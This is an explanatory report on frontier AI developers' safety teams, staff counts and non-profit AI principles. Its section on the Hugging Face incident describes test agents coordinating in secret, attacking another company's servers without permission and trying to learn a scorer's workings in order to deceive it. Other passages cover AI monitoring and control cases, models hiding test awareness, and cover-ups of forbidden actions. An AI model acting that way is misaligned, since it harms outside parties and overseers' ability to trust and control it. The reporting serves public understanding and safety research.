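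An OpenAI employee advertised jobs on the company's Preparedness team in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, and expected the team to be OpenAI's main group for assessing catastrophic risk. The advertisement mentions only two early members besides the team's leader, Aleksander Madry, who represented OpenAI as head of Preparedness at a US Senate forum in December 2023.

The team also ran a public competition to find possible catastrophic misuses it had not thought of, offering $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interfering with patients' medication. About 70% of entrants stressed the models' power to persuade, a risk that OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025.

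OpenAI removed Madry from the role in July 2024, and The Obsolete Newsletter reported that his safety duties passed to another team, where they were "effectively deprioritized". In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He had been in charge for about five months when OpenAI's models attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products, and it meant to isolate them from the internet and one another.

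Both barriers failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text anyway, but they reasoned that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did not improve any scores.

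OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives further evidence that impossible tasks drove the behaviour. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's servers and paused, then went ahead after another posted "GO".

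Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know of the Hugging Face breach for about a week. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents, and OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

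OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI had also invested in software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

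OpenAI made several changes afterwards, in addition to the training pause that it also linked to its Astra model:

- It now monitors the written reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- It isolates test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other.
- It rewards models during training for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.
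- It trains models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.
- It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or restart it.

The last change most directly addresses the warning in May, because better software would not have helped if the people who saw the problem did not tell those who could act on it. METR cannot confirm that account of the failure, because OpenAI's internal response and planned remedies were outside its investigators' remit. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 full transcripts and free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their findings. METR stated that the removals did not affect its main conclusions. The transcripts give METR good evidence of the agents' behaviour, but almost all the evidence about OpenAI's own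 conduct comes from the company itself.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI was already reorganising its safety work when the attack took place. On 11 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The attack cannot have caused this change, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

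In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and neither side appears to have changed its account since.

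Neither account disputes that OpenAI divided responsibility for catastrophic risks by subject among senior staff, or that the work continues. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. Brockman did not deny the restructuring. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quoted him as saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

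Whether these leaders and their staff still form a team remains in dispute. OpenAI's denial would be fair if they meet every week, share a budget and write a joint assessment of each new model. But if they each work for a different research manager and share little except a reporting line to Jain, "disbanded" would be a reasonable description. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with either arrangement. It also leaves unclear whether Jain is the new vice president or works under that person, which affects how easily she could oppose a research decision.

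The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That count omits Mission Alignment, which brings the total to four if the Financial Times is right, or three if OpenAI is right.

### Separate teams or embedded staff

The dispute stems from a disagreement about where safety staff should work. A separate team has its own leader and does not answer to the people who want to release the model, so it can more easily tell them no. It can also consider all the risks together. If a cybersecurity group finds that a model can break into ordinary company networks, and an alignment group finds that it sometimes conceals what it is doing, each group might consider its own finding manageable. Someone who reads both findings will see that the model could break into a network and hide that it had done so.

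Staff inside research and product teams can influence a model earlier. By the time a separate team tests a finished model, its developers have spent most of the money, and the tests can do little except delay the release. A safety researcher who helps design the training can remove an impossible task, or reward the model for giving up on it, before the model learns to cheat. Problems also get fixed faster when the person who finds them sits beside the engineer who can fix them. The Next Web, which criticised the reorganisation, accepted that a central team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on".

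OpenAI's separate safety teams show that independence is of little use without authority. Superalignment had famous leaders and a public promise, but it needed the executives' approval for its chips and often did not get it. Preparedness could assess a model, but OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release it. Supporters of separate teams want them to have a guaranteed budget and the power to stop a release. OpenAI has never really tried that arrangement, so its record is a poor argument against it.

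The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. The dangerous behaviour developed during training, where embedded staff would have had the best chance of correcting it. But one team saw the warning signs in May, and the managers who needed that information did not have it in July. A team with an overall view should prevent that kind of failure, yet Preparedness was still a separate team at the time and did not prevent this one. OpenAI has described the team that saw the signs only as "an internal team". If it was a research team, OpenAI may have had too few safety staff among its researchers. If it was a safety team, its staff were in the right place but lacked a way to make others act.

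OpenAI's delay of Astra in August is the best evidence that the new arrangement works, since the company held back a valuable model after it had divided up the work of Preparedness. But OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision, and the attack a month earlier had made caution much easier to defend. OpenAI also acted under a framework that Preparedness had been responsible for, so the separate team may still have influenced the decision. If so, the next few years will be a better test, as OpenAI revises that framework without it.

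Employees who work close to the product can find it hard to slow things down. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, moving safety staff within the company will not help much, because they will face the same pressure everywhere.

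That month OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

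Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information the three shared. A company that lets outside investigators see its most sensitive systems needs strict confidentiality rules. Still, the researchers feared that the firings, and how OpenAI talked about them, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was entitled to fire the three. The researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

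A company can combine the two arrangements. Safety staff could work beside the engineers every day but answer to someone outside the research organisation, who sets their pay and can halt a training run. OpenAI's description of specialists who all report to one head of safety comes fairly close to this, but Jain may not be able to stop a run that the executives in charge of research want to continue. OpenAI's new incident rules are supposed to establish who has that power, but the public summary does not name anyone.

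## Safety teams at other developers and the number of people in them

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, all have safety teams. Reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI. The companies rarely publish staff numbers, so the size of these teams is much harder to find out than what they do. The most detailed estimate is that about 1,100 people worked in the whole AI safety field in 2025. But a columnist's 2026 count for four companies was reportedly more than three times that estimate's figures for the same four.

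### What the companies told the survey

In a questionnaire for its July 2026 AI Safety Index, which grades nine developers, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their tasks and give the number of technical staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. Companies had to count each person only once, under that person's main team.

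Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai's published answer to this question contains a number. The table also shows how many papers the Institute found on preventing large-scale harm from AI.

| Developer | Safety teams it named | Technical staff | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number | 46 |
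| Google DeepMind | No published answer | No published answer | 40 |
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects | No number | 28 |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number | 9 |
| Alibaba | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | 4 |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" | 0 |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | 0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta presumably know roughly how many people work in the teams they named. They may regard staffing as a trade secret or expect the number to look small.

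Such answers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as one of its two safety leaders, but he was leaving by 11 July.

### Anthropic's alignment, red-team and safeguards work

Anthropic's *Research* page lists seven research teams, including alignment, interpretability and the Frontier Red Team. It also lists teams that study AI's effects on the economy and on society. Any count of Anthropic's safety staff depends on whether it includes these last teams.

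Anthropic's alignment team trains the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also tests whether Claude behaves that way, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. The team is therefore partly testing its own work, which is one reason to want outside testers as well. Jan Leike joined Anthropic to work on alignment in May 2024, soon after resigning from OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken in tests and in use inside the company.

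Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tries to find the limits of what a model can do, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

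According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team has since launched a service that looks for flaws in open-source software whose maintainers sign up. The maintainers can then repair a flaw before an attacker with a similar model finds it. Their time to do so depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The team has also published a study of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model, and the spread of advanced cyber abilities.

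Anthropic's safeguards staff try to stop people from misusing Claude, and the company announced a research team for this work in 2025. It also pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers, through a "bug bounty" programme with hundreds of participants. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants combined.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test.

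Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic the same month to run OpenAI's Preparedness team. Leike had earlier moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the number of arrivals and departures is weak evidence of which company takes safety more seriously.

### Interpretability changes course

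Anthropic has had an interpretability team since the company was founded in 2021. The team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully, by breaking a model down into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

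One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it will do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for OpenAI because the measures it took after the Hugging Face incident rely heavily on software that reads such reasoning. If a model can plan an attack without writing anything down, monitors have to examine its internal activity instead.

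The team also has more incidents to investigate. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own explanation may be false.

A complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult to produce, whereas translating its internal activity into words has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this:

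1. The researchers record an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one moment.
2. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation in ordinary language.
3. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. The researchers train both copies together, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

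Suppose a user's questions suggest that she is a nurse, and the activation contains this information. If the description leaves it out, the second copy will probably reconstruct the numbers less accurately, so training favours descriptions that include it.

The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so nothing directly rewards a description for being true or readable. The two copies could converge on wording that reproduces the numbers well but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

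They used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude had recognised a test without saying so in its answer. Apollo Research had found it hard to judge models for this reason.

Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. That is well short of Dario Amodei's hope in 2025 that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

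Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explained that the team was moving away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks and towards problems it could solve directly. It noted that researchers had uncovered models' secret goals, and suppressed a model's awareness of its situation, with only a very incomplete understanding of the network. The team now relies more on tasks with measurable results, such as testing whether a new tool can uncover a secret that researchers have trained a model to keep.

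There is still a case for the older ambition of fully explaining the network, because a tool that works on planted secrets may miss a problem that nobody thought to plant, and a full explanation would in principle reveal it. But a developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for an explanation that may take many years, and the evidence both teams cite suggests that partial tools are already useful.

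One of the Index's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability at all, because "detection is not prevention". The objection applies when a company detects a problem and carries on anyway. It is too strong if a monitor can stop an action before it does damage, or if investigators can trace bad behaviour to a fault in training and remove it. The team's new priorities include both kinds of work.

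### Google DeepMind's plan

DeepMind had a safety group by 2016. In April 2025 its safety researchers published a long plan for preventing severe harm from AI as capable as roughly the top 1% of skilled adults. They named four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural" risks) and focused on technical measures against the first two.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the intended goals, and the second is to secure the computer systems around it so that a model with bad goals can do little harm. Before using a model, the developer would have to set out its evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm (an "inability case") or that the developer would catch the model if it tried (a "control case").

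For example, if a model repeatedly fails to break out of a sealed test network, DeepMind could make an inability case for letting it work on the company's own computers. That case becomes harder to make as models improve. Once a model can break out, DeepMind would need to show that its monitors notice every serious attempt, and it would have to test those monitors against a model that is trying to evade them.

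The company's safety framework assigns an AGI Safety Council to review periodically how DeepMind carries it out. But it does not describe an executive with specific responsibility for risk, so it is unclear who would have to accept or reject a weak safety case.

### Meta and xAI

In November 2023, Meta broke up an earlier safety team, Responsible AI, and moved most of its members to other AI work. Its present safety team is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta created in 2025. This team tests models for dangerous abilities and works on alignment, and a separate team handles AI security. Recent work includes a safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark, a model that outside evaluators were able to test before its release.

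Meta's safety framework, rewritten in April 2026, requires the company's Chief AI Officer to make sure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power. This gives the director a better claim to resources, although Meta decides how much is enough. The same revision changed the response to a model at the highest risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which removed the director's clearest rule for halting a dangerous project.

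The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no continuing work on existential risk. They recommended that the company build a substantial safety team. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, which asked about teams, though it had answered the 2025 edition.

A company that gave no answer may still have safety staff. xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, so someone should at least be formally responsible for them. But the framework names no advisory, audit or oversight body, and the Institute found no technical safety papers from the company. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of a newspaper column, mentions reports of a safety team of two or three people. If those reports are right, the reviewers' description is fair, because so few people could hardly test a frontier model for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss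 of control.

### Z.ai and Alibaba

Z.ai described its Safety Center's task as "immediate product safety". The center's staff build classifiers, prevent users from bypassing the model's restrictions and control what the model does online. Z.ai also told the Institute that it records and analyses how its employees use its models, and that it had held a live emergency drill within the past year. It named no team for long-term research.

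Chinese regulation may partly explain this focus. Providers there must assess the security of generative AI services before release, register algorithms and label AI-generated content. They risk suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company with about ten safety engineers will probably put them on work that the regulator checks. No binding Chinese rule yet requires tests for the extreme risks that most concern the Frontier Red Team or METR.

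Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models, which can change how a model behaves, and the company's general security team, which can protect the systems in which people use it. The reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave, and thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

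Both Chinese companies received slightly higher marks for having dedicated teams. Z.ai's increase was based on a short survey answer, which no published research supports.

### The estimate of 1,100 people

Companies have published few figures, so outsiders have tried to count safety staff from public information. In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 100 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he raised the estimates to about 600 and 500.

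McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list about 70 technical safety organisations and 45 others. He then made an informed guess at the number of staff at each one, based on its website, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time equivalent staff working on technical safety, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5.

The average yearly growth over the three years is the cube root of the ratio of the later number to the earlier one, minus one. For technical work, the number doubled from 300 to 600, and the cube root of 2 is about 1.26, so it grew by about 26% a year.

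| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

These rates probably overstate the growth, because McAleese's second list included organisations that the first had missed, some of which already existed in 2022. If the true number of people doing technical work in 2022 was 400, growth was only about 14% a year.

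McAleese's own curve for technical staff since 2010 shows growth of 21% a year, but he assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it had in 2025, which makes the figures for the early years too high. He estimated that about 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2015. A commenter who had been in the field that year thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

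Other commenters disputed entries on the lists:

- One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30.
- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical FTEs there, where McAleese had 10.
- Someone at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people thought that only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

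McAleese's figure of 50 technical FTEs at the British AI Security Institute in 2025 also looks low, since the institute had more than 100 technical staff that year.

The lists omit xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. They include policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. One commenter objected more generally that McAleese had counted people at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out many academics who do similar work without using the label. McAleese accepted this. Another commenter noticed that he had consistently revised his figures upwards and suggested that the technical count might be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. McAleese replied that the revisions were partly due to a change in his method.

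### Olson's count for four companies

The columnist Parmy Olson gave a much higher count of company staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026). She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to Mentat, the column counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

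The arithmetic is correct, since 373 is 3.4% of 11,000. The number also fits the comparison with a flight, because a large airliner holds 300 to 400 people. But the opening of the column, which calls the count "a rough estimate", does not include the number 373, so it is second-hand and should carry less weight than a number taken directly from Olson.

Mentat attributes about 200 of the total to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. McAleese's figures for the same companies, including the policy staff he listed, are far lower.

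| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026, as reported by Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 80 | About 170, by subtraction |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 105 | About 373 |

Hiring cannot explain much of this difference. At 40% growth a year, a total of 105 people would have grown to about 124 in the six months between the counts.

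More likely, the two authors counted different jobs. McAleese counted people who worked full-time on technical safety research or policy. Mentat points out that the reported count does not define "safety role", so it may include staff who remove abusive accounts or answer complaints about harmful content. Their work is necessary, but hiring 100 more of them would not help a company find out whether its model conceals its goals. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, but for different groups of people.

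### Counting papers instead

A 2026 project counted research papers instead of using staff lists. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The project used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about AI safety or about something else, such as fairness, reliability or general capabilities. The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects. The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders.

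The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), though the 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers per year rose from 48 to 744, about 150% a year. McAleese's count of technical staff grew by only 26% a year over the same period.

This is partly because most of the papers came from outside the organisations he counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or about 16%. The project estimates that it probably missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the result. Many university researchers seem to have taken up safety research without joining a safety organisation.

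The main weakness is the classification. An abstract may mention safety because the subject has become popular, and the boundary between AI safety and ordinary reliability is vague. The project published its instructions and the model's explanation for each classification, so others can at least check them.

The number of AI safety papers depends on the definition used. Stanford HAI counted 162 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2019, while this project counted nine at three. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 641 and this project counted 744. AI safety papers therefore roughly quadrupled in six years by Stanford HAI's count, but increased more than eightyfold by this project's.

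Conference papers are also a poor measure of what companies' safety teams do, because much of that work appears in blog posts and reports or stays inside the company. The project found 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it has bad goals. Google DeepMind's name appeared on 107 of the papers and Anthropic's on 51. In the Future of Life Institute's collection, which is not limited to conferences, Anthropic had 46 and Google DeepMind had 40.

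### What a headcount misses

The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety can fall without any loss to safety. If a company with 100 safety researchers among 1,000 employees hires another 1,000 people to sell its products, the share drops from 10% to 5%, but the researchers can do as much as before. The number of researchers can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect how much they have to check. One hundred may be plenty for a company that releases one model a year but far too few for one that releases ten and runs thousands of agents on its own computers.

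Headcounts also leave out people who work for a company's safety teams without being employees. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers supervise outsiders on safety projects, and Google DeepMind's staff supervise researchers through MATS, a training programme. By the conference project's count, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any company did. A developer can therefore add to safety research without enlarging its own safety team.

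Developers increasingly use computing power for work that once required more staff. Anthropic's automated system reportedly found as much as hundreds of bounty participants did, yet it may need only a few engineers to run. At OpenAI, monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. Neither system would add much to a count of employees. A developer could therefore improve its safeguards while its safety team shrank, provided enough people remained to investigate what the monitors found.

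The size of a team also doesn't show whether anyone has to act on its advice. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people but often could not get the chips it needed. When the Institute asked about teams, it did not ask whether they could stop a release.

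## Non-profit principles and company grades, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several non-profits called on governments to prohibit certain kinds of AI. Some earlier documents, such as the Toronto Declaration, had also called for laws, but the Future of Life Institute had mostly addressed developers. It invited executives to Asilomar in 2017 to help write its principles, but left them out of a January 2026 meeting where unions, religious groups and campaigners agreed on a new list, which includes criminal penalties for some AI executives. The Institute also has experts grade AI companies on safety, and the highest grade in July 2026 was a C+.

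### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised it. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are never acceptable, and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

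The signatories gave governments a deadline but left them to choose the red lines. The organisers only gave examples, such as putting AI in control of nuclear weapons or building a system that nobody can shut down. Leaving the choice open made the call easier to sign, because someone worried about mass surveillance and someone worried about AI that copies itself could both support it. But governments would still have to do the hardest work, which is deciding exactly what to forbid. To ban AI that helps people make biological weapons, for example, they would have to decide how much help is too much, a question Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled with in their own safety frameworks.

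The United States was a major obstacle to an agreement between governments. Two days after the launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected international attempts to control AI centrally. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, because they are American. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

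On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a narrower but stricter demand in its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that this "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to the Institute's communications manager, Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

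The Institute's 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause for six months. This ban has no end date and only governments could enforce it, but it covers less. For example, a company could keep improving a model that reads medical scans, however good the model became at that one task.

One objection is that neither condition is measurable. It is unclear, for example, whether there would be a broad consensus if 70% of AI researchers expected superintelligence to be safe and 30% expected a catastrophe. The Institute did not specify what percentage would be enough or who would measure it.

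Scientists would probably also struggle to agree that a system will be safe before anyone has built it. Supporters of the ban can reply that researchers learn from weaker systems, as OpenAI's Superalignment team tried to do when it had a small model supervise GPT-4. If those lessons do not apply to superintelligence, the ban would be permanent in practice. Some signatories would probably welcome that, but others may have signed because they expected the ban to end.

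Dawn reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Institute of "doomerism" that will slow innovation and cede ground to China. A ban in one country could well have that effect if other countries carried on, so the case for a ban depends heavily on an international agreement, which the statement does not mention.

### The New Orleans meeting

The Institute then included the ban in a much longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Participants wrote it at several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. The Institute published it on 4 March.

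*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people met in New Orleans and did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The Future of Life Institute's website for the meeting lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, a trade union institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also lists parents who blamed social media or chatbots for their children's deaths, and Marc Rotenberg, who had worked on The Public Voice's 2018 guidelines.

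The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky of the Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. The Institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre gave another reason, which was that people who had been colleagues at the time of Asilomar were now running corporations that raced one another to build artificial general intelligence. He said the US government could have restrained them but was backing them.

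At least 94% of those present in New Orleans approved each position in the Declaration. At Asilomar, where developers were present, the threshold had been 90%. The New Orleans figure is strong evidence that left and right can agree about AI, since some of the participants oppose each other on almost everything else. It is much weaker evidence that people who worry about AI agree with people who don't, because the organisers had mainly invited people who worry about it.

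News reports, including Dawn's, gave the number of principles as 34. The current text has 33:

| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Powerful systems need an off-switch |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work |
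| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Developers are legally liable for inadequate safety controls |

The extra principle probably came from a draft on the meeting's website, which lists "Capability Honesty" under two themes.

By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the principles. The number of organisations is a poor measure of support, because the published list repeats several names and includes very small businesses as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In the Future of Life Institute's PDF version, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Some used this leeway, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the trade union body, which added a statement of its own priorities, such as stronger bargaining rights for workers.

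Signing the Declaration may commit a signatory to little. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a signatory, yet in November 2025, as head of Microsoft's AI division, he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He could argue that his team will wait for those conditions, or that he supports the ban's general aim but not its terms.

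### What changed since Asilomar

The Declaration clearly draws on the Asilomar principles and in places copies whole sentences from them, though Aguirre told Nguyen that it was not an attempt to redo them.

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of aims that people have set | The quoted words are the same, without the part about aims. A new sentence comes first: "Humanity must remain in control" |
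| Shared prosperity | The prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity" | "Benefits" join prosperity, and "all of humanity" disappears |
| Self-improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must" be under strict controls | Nobody may design a system that can copy itself or "autonomously self-improve" |
| Limits of AI ability | People should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become | No equivalent. Companies must be honest about their systems' "capabilities and limitations" |
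| Failures | It should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm | It should also be possible to find out "who is responsible" |

The changes on human control fix a weakness. Under the Declaration, people should also have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override an AI system. A bank that left all its loan decisions to such a system would have to keep staff who could reverse a refusal. But the Declaration does not specify which humans should be in control, so a rejected applicant still gets no right to have anyone review her case.

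The change on self-improvement is the largest. The Asilomar drafters accepted self-improving systems under strict controls, while the New Orleans drafters wanted nobody to build them. The New Orleans drafters also dropped the condition about rapid growth, so the ban includes even slow improvement. The ban's scope remains unclear. If a model writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves each step, the company can argue that the improvement is not autonomous. That argument is much weaker if the engineer approves hundreds of changes an hour without reading them.

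The Asilomar principle on the limits of AI ability advised everyone about what to expect from future AI, while the Declaration's principle requires companies to describe the systems they already have. The drafters may have thought the old advice unnecessary after nine years of progress, though not all their allies would accept that advice today. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wrote in its supplement that "we must recognize the limitations that exist for this technology".

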